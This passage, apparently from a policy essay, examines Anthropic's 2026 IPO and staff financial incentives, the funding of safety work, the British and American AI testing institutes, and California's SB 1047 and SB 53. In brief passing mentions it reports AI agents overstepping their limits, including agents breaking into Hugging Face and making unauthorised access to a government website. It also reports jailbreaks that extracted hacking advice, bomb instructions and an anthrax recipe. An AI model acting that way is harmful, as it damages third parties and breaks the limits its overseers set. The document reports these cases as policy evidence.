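Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), each of the seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion between them. That averages about $44 million each, though early staff have far more than recent recruits. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and about 600 have more than $100 million.

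Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, and many must wait until spring to sell or give away most of the rest. Suppose a safety researcher with $10 million in shares sold a tenth. If delaying a model then cut the share price by 20%, the researcher would lose $1.8 million on paper, and so would each colleague with the same holding. The researcher might still argue for the delay, but it would be a lot to expect all of those colleagues to do the same.

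Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's mission, can appoint four of the seven directors. All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the trust in a dispute about safety. If a majority of shareholders backed dissolution, the trust would survive only if at least one of the founders, all of whom are very rich, refused. Amodei said on listing day that the company would take as long as it needed to make its models safe and would not bend to business or political pressure.

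Anthropic acknowledges the problem for outside reviewers in its policy. Neither an outside organisation that reviews a Risk Report nor the individuals who do the work may have a financial interest in the company. But Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each report. The board and the trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

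Version 3.0 came nine months before the listing, so the listing is too simple an explanation for it. But staff already held valuable private shares by then, so the timing doesn't rule out that financial interest influenced them. Shareholders have a reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy the company, but they can lose no more than their investment, while a catastrophe could harm billions of people who own no shares.

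### Who pays for AI safety work

Money from AI companies also reaches people who have never worked at one. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety work. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, how much it can give depends on Anthropic's success.

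Much more money may follow. Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company is putting 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund. The fund will receive more shares if the price rises far enough. HeadTopics' *Anthropic's IPO Reveals $156 Billion Philanthropic Plan Tied to Effective Altruism*, an aggregator's report, estimates that staff have pledged another $23 billion and that the company will add $53 billion to match it. Charities hoping for some of this money have a reason to avoid criticizing Anthropic, even if nobody asks them to.

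It is harder to tell which kinds of AI work these donors favour. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that total includes global health and animal welfare. Neither it nor Anthropic's fund appears to have published a budget that separates AI research, policy advice and protest, or to have explained when it would turn down a protest group. The fund's first grant, of $200 million, will pay for studies of AI's effect on jobs. The likely recipients that HeadTopics names, such as Longview Philanthropy and GiveWell, are grantmakers and charities rather than protest groups.

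A preference for research wouldn't prove that donors are protecting their shares, because a foundation with no link to Anthropic might well make the same choices. Foundations can judge a research proposal more easily than a protest, and American law restricts how private foundations can pay for lobbying. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter, has money of its own. Politico reported in 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had given it cryptocurrency worth about $660 million.

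Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects his organisation to grow but says there is "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches". According to Pollard, effective altruists, who try to give where donations do the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They learned this from the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading backer who went to prison for fraud. Having several funders helps less if they all own shares in the same company.

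### Dissent, moderation and the capture of outsiders

Some insiders keep their independence despite financial incentives. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. But we can infer little from one resignation about how many colleagues agree with him and stay quiet.

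Buteau and Bagiński (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, propose a way to test whether safety staff have been captured. They argue that many people who join AI companies for the sake of safety would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, and should say so publicly. They could do this without resigning or insulting their employers. If a few hundred staff spoke out and kept their jobs, fears of capture would look exaggerated. Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, the way OpenAI's old exit agreements did, but social pressure to stay quiet is harder to remove.

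Defenders of inside work also argue that moderates reason better than radicals. To win a small change at a company, moderates have to know how it works and persuade specialists who will notice a mistake, while radicals can get by with seeing the people there as faceless villains. Activists call this a caricature, and some of their campaigns have depended on the exact wording of a company's testing promises. The moderates' claim is probably partly right, since regular argument with experts does catch errors. But experts at an AI company will quickly spot a false claim about how models are trained, while they may be slow to question whether anyone should train them.

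Outsiders face pressures too. A campaigner who said the danger had fallen would disappoint followers and might lose donations, and a writer with an angry audience learns which posts people share. Nothing in the bargaining experiments suggests that people who played the injured motorcyclist were fairer than those who played the driver. But outsiders usually have far less money at stake, and protest groups don't decide when to release a model.

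### What might protect people's judgement

Telling people about bias does little good. In the work that Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed, participants who read about self-serving bias mostly expected to find it in their opponents. But having participants list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. An AI company could copy this with little effort by asking the people who want to release a model to write the strongest case for holding it back.

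Disclosing a financial interest doesn't reliably protect an audience from biased advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive exaggerated more than those who could hide it, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this. A researcher who mentions their Anthropic shares at the start of a talk may still leave the audience misled.

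Anthropic's history gives mixed evidence on whether red lines stated in advance work. The old policy pushed the company to build better safeguards, but its leaders rewrote the promise to pause before it forced a long and costly pause. Karnofsky says he has a private document on when a unilateral pause would be right. If he gave a copy to someone outside the company, that person could later check whether his standards had changed. Any employee could do the same with a list of events that would make them resign.

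Pledging equity removes only part of the incentive. A founder with $20 billion who gives away 80% keeps $4 billion, and HeadTopics reports that the company describes the founders' pledges as revocable. Even a donor who keeps nothing may want the shares to rise in order to give more. Selling or refusing the shares avoids this problem, but few people will do either, and those who do may be the least at risk of capture.

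Friends outside the industry could help with the non-financial parts of capture. They would need to know enough about AI to argue back, and not be hoping for a job or grant from the company. Nobody seems to have tested whether such friends change what insiders do. They may also be hard to find, because AI safety is a small field where researchers, funders and company staff often share friends and sometimes houses.

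## Officials and advisers in the British and American governments

Ian Hogarth, a tech investor and early backer of Anthropic, is one of the few people in AI who did sell their shares. In April 2023 he published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for the race to "God-like AI" to slow down. Two months later British ministers put him in charge of a taskforce on advanced AI, and he gave up his Anthropic stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hogarth called the sale "expensive" but right. His taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute, which he now chairs.

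### What officials can do that campaigners cannot

Officials and advisers draft rules, design tests, hire specialists and brief ministers in private, while campaigners can only ask for these things to be done. In spring 2026 a team at the institute got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice. The team shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the weakness and report back. Outside researchers also find weaknesses, such as the academics in Italy who used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model. But the institute often tests a model before its release, when a fix can still protect everyone.

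Advisers can also change a text while it is still a draft. Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), worked on the Hiroshima AI Process, in which companies publicly answer a standard list of questions about their safety practices. His group got questions added about whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a model's risks would become unreasonable.

He thinks technically trained newcomers often waste their access by treating each meeting as their only shot, a style he calls the "bazooka". That can work on a parliament with hundreds of members, but in a government's executive branch perhaps three or four people matter for AI, and they all know each other, so one bad meeting can lose an adviser access to all of them. He has had more success helping officials with whatever they are working on that month. Weeks or months later they call with a question closer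 to his real concern, and by then they trust him. He admits that an adviser who never explains the danger risks becoming a sycophant, which is another way of being cognitively captured.

### How Britain built a testing institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in May 2023. He recalls that the pace of development surprised even them. In November, he announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The New York Times traces the institute to the May meeting, although the government had announced its predecessor, a taskforce with £100 million in funding, in April.

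Several people can claim some credit for this. The company heads asked for attention, Sunak wanted Britain to lead on the subject, and officials set up the institute. Campaigners had also helped put AI risk in the news that spring with an open letter calling for a pause. Charbel accepts that outside pressure may have created opportunities for insiders, but adds that someone still had to act on them.

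In February 2025 a new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had included both safety and security in its remit. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had dropped bias from the institute's remit. People worried about catastrophe lost much less, because the institute still studies whether models behave as intended and how to control them if they don't.

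By 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In April it was the only government body outside America to receive Mythos, a model Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and notes that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Most of its staff can earn no more than £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. In October the Treasury promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

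The AI Security Institute still can't make a company hand over a model, and companies don't tell it how they train their best ones. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding powers. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

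This weakness became clear in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had tested them. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* recounts that the institute confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside America had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. British ministers spent weeks talking to the companies and the American government. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. He also warned that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

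So private diplomacy appears to have restored at least some of the access, but it did not create a right to that access. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

### American fellows and their funders

In the United States, one route into government was to place experts in existing offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded largely by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), pays for specialists in AI and other technologies to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico for its October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Horizon's fellows were drawing policymakers towards speculative catastrophes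 and away from present harms. They also suspected that licensing powerful models, an idea popular in the same network, would protect leading companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda. Its defenders could add that the offices choose and supervise their own fellows, and that outside funding is an old practice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. In December 2023, Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were among the companies helping to pay for its AI fellows.

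This answers the charge that a donor was giving orders, but a donor can have influence without giving orders if a programme mostly attracts people who share the donor's worries. However, a congressional office with no AI expert of its own will probably get its information from company lobbyists, who have a larger stake in the outcome. Publishing each fellow's funding and host office would help readers judge the advice, although the experiments on disclosure suggest they may not discount it enough.

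### The executive order and the shrinking test centre

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 shows how quickly officials can act when a president agrees with them. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Congress didn't have to vote on the order, which also made it easy to undo. President Trump repealed it within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

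The American AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials had set up inside the standards agency NIST, outlived the order because it tested models under voluntary agreements. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the core mission had survived with bipartisan support. In January 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

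In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In June the administration ordered the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), a Republican senator raised reports of that order with two White House officials. However, the centre's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, so the order may not have covered foreign models, or may have come slightly later.

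The centre also had little say in the year's biggest decision about a model. In June the Commerce Department, its parent department, put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this to a struggle between people with influence over the president. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, and his staff seem to have tested Mythos or Fable days earlier, but the results apparently made little difference. Transformer isn't a neutral judge of the centre's importance, because it wants a stronger centre and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. Still, its account of who made the decision fits with the centre's loss of two directors in one year.

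The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match the term Trump prefers. Its mandate is fairly broad on paper. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre's freedom to report has shrunk more than its duties. By November it had no permanent head, and White House officials had asked its leaders to report to them informally, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

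### Why one body lasted

Party politics probably explains more of the difference than legal power does, since neither institute can force companies to cooperate. The Biden administration announced the American institute within days of Biden's executive order, which Trump had campaigned on repealing. In Britain, a Conservative prime minister founded the institute and two Labour prime ministers have kept it.

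The American centre also has a smaller budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A well-funded institute can hire people who find flaws that companies want to know about, which gives the companies a reason to keep sharing models. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British and none found by the Americans, though the Americans may have found others that were not published.

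Until September 2026 the chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, first under Keir Starmer and then under his successor, Andy Burnham. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in setting up the institute. Burns, by contrast, lost his job partly because the administration disliked his former employer.

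Finally, British testing threatens fewer powerful people. Most frontier companies are American, so a finding in Washington can affect export rules and fortunes in ways that a finding in London usually can't. If so, the British institute may have lasted partly because it had less power to hurt anyone. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, but money and good staff alone would not have protected the American centre from a hostile White House.

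### Work that nobody can see

Charbel thinks people in AI safety undervalue inside work because they rarely see it. He says 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible, mostly private memos and letters to a single policymaker, and guesses that about 90% of policy work inside administrations is too. An adviser who boasts of changing a minister's mind may not get another meeting. Funders therefore support the reports and campaigns they can see, and ambitious people choose careers that others will notice.

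He may be right, but the same secrecy would also hide an adviser's failure to achieve anything. A commenter who works on AI in France doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the outcomes it claimed partial credit for, and Charbel edited his post to say that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of the rooms where the decisions he listed were made. The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. Bad public work attracts criticism, but other advocates may never hear about a clumsy private briefing that exhausts the patience of the few officials who matter, so nobody corrects the mistake.

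Charbel measures his work partly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators and campaigns publicly, replies that officials tend to cite language they already found acceptable, so frequent citations may mean that the adviser has adapted to the government. A better test would compare a dated memo with the drafts written before and after it. The Hiroshima questions could pass this test. For most private advice, the evidence will be unavailable for years, since British government papers normally reach the National Archives after two decades.

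### What alarm costs an adviser

Many insiders avoid talking about extinction because an adviser has little to offer once ministers stop believing them. Opponents of regulation use "doomer" as a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That August, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong because the leading models were improving at similar rates and none had raced ahead. In October he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation.

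Transformer reported that Anton Leicht, the critic of a popular AI movement, fears public campaigning exposes reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". But Vance and Sacks had other reasons to resist regulation, including competition with China and close ties to the industry. They might still have insulted campaigners who used softer language.

By September 2026 Sacks had left that post and was backing warnings from Altman and Amodei and the idea of a slowdown, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Trump largely dismissed the warnings, and Clayton rejected a pause because other countries would continue. Charbel only half agrees with the argument that events such as the release of Mythos did more to alert people than any open letter had, because officials then took hacking more seriously but not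 biological weapons or loss of control.

The warnings have a mixed record. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of any. Warnings about hacking have held up much better, given the attack on Hugging Face, the breaches by Anthropic's models, and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to information on an Australian government website. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. The British testers got a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax, but that doesn't show that a novice could follow it. Nothing so far has tested the claim that AI could cause human extinction.

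An adviser who correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 10% can still lose credibility, because nine times out of ten the disaster won't happen and the adviser will look like an alarmist. Writing down the probability and the date helps, though a busy minister may remember only the warning.

There is some experimental evidence against another common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more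 about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

That study doesn't show whether a warning lowers trust in the person who gives it. The closest evidence comes from climate science. For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans posts by a fictional climate scientist. His credibility fell when he called for more nuclear power plants, but not when he urged action in general. An adviser on AI may therefore risk more credibility by backing an unpopular remedy than by describing the danger. But the participants judged a stranger from a single post, and a minister who has heard the same warning for years may be less patient.

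## California's frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2026

While the British and American governments relied mostly on voluntary agreements with AI companies, California's legislature tried to make safety promises legally binding. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and exactly a year later he signed Wiener's milder bill, SB 53. Because Wiener, Newsom and many of the campaigners were involved both times, the reasons for the different outcomes are easier than usual to identify.

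### What SB 1047 required

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose and campaign for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, an independent auditor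 would check compliance every year.

SB 1047's ban on release went well beyond the companies' own safety frameworks, which let executives decide whether a risk is acceptable. The bill would have allowed the state attorney general to ask a court to overrule them.

### Bargaining over the text

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. The company did not support the bill, but promised to support it if lawmakers made all the changes it wanted. Anthropic (2024) objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state seek large penalties for poor precautions before any disaster. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

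Anthropic wanted companies to write their own protocols and the state mainly to punish those that failed to publish them, didn't follow them, or lied about them. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the company's protocol when deciding whether the company was liable. This would give companies a reason to write good protocols, but that incentive would be weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay for damage that far exceeds its assets.

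Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited most fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against it. He also strengthened one part of the bill by requiring companies to publish their protocols and audit reports. Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, though academics and open-source developers had asked for changes too.

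He kept other provisions that Anthropic disliked, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a duty on cloud providers to identify customers who might train a large model. Dario Amodei told Newsom on 21 August that the bill was about halfway to the version Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. This lukewarm support still helped the sponsors, because a company the bill would regulate had said it could probably comply.

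Other opponents had less interest in a deal. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. According to CalChamber (2024), some academic researchers feared that it would discourage companies from releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and called forecasts of AI risk unscientific. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported that members of California's delegation in Congress also opposed the bill.

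OpenAI also opposed SB 1047. The blog post *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* expressed doubt that the company would support an identical federal law. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his own, but expected an "uphill fight" to get one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). More than two years later, Congress had not passed one.

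### Public support and the veto

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers in the world, and some Hollywood figures. On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. They used their standing as insiders to put public pressure on the governor, and some contradicted their own employer. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, ran three polls of Californians on the bill. Polls can show a politician that a position is safe to take, but the institute had an interest in the results, and most respondents had probably never heard of the bill before the pollster described it.

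The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom then vetoed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and promised to work on a solution "including legislation and regulation".

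Supporters thought Newsom had exaggerated the burden. thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. This describes much of the bill fairly, but the bill also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the companies had more reason to fear that ban than any paperwork.

### The working group and SB 53

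On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would advise the state on AI safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The working group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It called for companies to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents, and for stronger whistleblower protections. It didn't endorse any bill.

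The Senate had already passed Wiener's bill SB 53 in May, by 37–0. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how he amended it in July to include the report's main ideas. The final version passed the Assembly 45–7 and the Senate 29–8, and took effect on 1 January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the full text.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
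|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train; some who modify such models; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models that take over 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Write, publish and follow a safety protocol; be able to shut models down; undergo yearly audits; withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments at each release; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
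| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm; the attorney general could seek damages | No new liability for the harm itself |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
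| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation involving a model trained with $200 million of computing power, and up to $60 million for a later one. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that could face one. But most of SB 1047's fines required harm or an imminent threat, while California can fine a company under SB 53 just for failing to publish a document or follow its own framework.

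SB 53 also defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to tell California when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. SB 1047 would have required a report if a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

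Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and SB 53 only requires them to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

### Why the second bill succeeded

The simplest explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 is that SB 53 required less of companies. The law firm Goodwin calls SB 1047 a "stricter version" of SB 53 in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But the two bills passed the legislature by similar margins, so the weaker requirements mattered mainly to the governor. His stated reasons for the veto don't fully explain why they mattered to him. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, takes no more account of where a model is used, and puts most of its duties on an even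 smaller group of rich companies. Newsom could argue that SB 53 rested on better evidence, and it does require the state to review its definitions every year. Still, he accepted the threshold the second time, which suggests that he had objected less to the threshold than to what SB 1047 required of companies above it.

Some of the industry also changed its position. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it relied on disclosure instead of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists eight registered opponents, all of them business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce. Neither OpenAI nor Andreessen Horowitz is on the list, but a trade association can oppose a bill for members who would rather not do so in public. The companies' softer stance probably made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill, but they softened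 largely because the text was milder.

The sponsors could hold Newsom to his promise of legislation. They showed where SB 53 followed each recommendation in his experts' report. He could still have vetoed the bill, but he would have had to explain why he was rejecting ideas from a group he had set up.

Public pressure alone can't explain the signing, because SB 1047 had the support of famous scientists, film stars and company employees and still failed. Pressure may have mattered more when Newsom vetoed that bill, since rejecting a popular bill without offering an alternative would have looked bad. He acknowledged that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI threats. But he had already ordered state agencies to study AI risks in September 2023, so he might have convened experts anyway.

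The evidence suggests that the milder text made SB 53 acceptable to Newsom, and that the fight over SB 1047 led him to commission the report that made SB 53 hard to reject. Insiders supplied most of the wording. The sponsors worked on the drafts, Anthropic proposed detailed changes, and academics wrote the principles. Letters, polls and press coverage gave Newsom a reason to care about the subject, but nobody has shown that they changed any of the wording. Some groups used both inside and outside strategies. Encode, for example, co-sponsored both bills and campaigned for them in public.

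### How far the industry shaped the law

Critics of company-backed regulation can point to the similarities between SB 53 and Anthropic's letter of July 2024. Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report incidents, no new regulator, no customer checks by cloud providers, narrower whistleblower protection, and freedom for companies to decide what went into their protocols. SB 53 meets all of these requests but lacks the main thing Anthropic had offered in return, a clearer route to liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed it a year after Amodei, in his August letter, had called incentives to make safety plans effective "essential" and warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

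SB 53's own sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Critics can reasonably question whether a law is a victory if companies were already doing most of what it requires. A weak law can also do harm if legislators treat the problem as solved.

The companies' defenders can reply that some developers had no safety framework in 2024, and that little stopped the others from misrepresenting theirs. SB 53 penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk and protects some of the staff who would know about them. Anthropic had also said that the much stronger SB 1047 was probably worth having, which is evidence against the idea that it only wanted to avoid regulation. The similarities between Anthropic's letter and SB 53 don't prove that the letter caused the bill's terms, since other businesses wanted many of the same changes and the working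 group recommended disclosure for its own reasons. But Anthropic had more influence over the wording than any protester, and it used that influence mostly to ask for lighter duties.

### New York, Illinois and the next California bills

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, and the version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, and brought most of the text close to SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In both states the legislature accepted strict duties and the governor insisted on milder ones, so companies that lost the vote could still get much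 of what they wanted by persuading the governor.

Illinois took up frontier AI in SB 315, while California returned to outside checks with SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Anthropic's August 2024 letter had suggested a similar system of private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state. Audits are of little use if the auditor wants to please the client, as the experiments on accountants showed, so rules about who may audit could matter as much as a requirement to hire an auditor.

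### The fight over federal preemption

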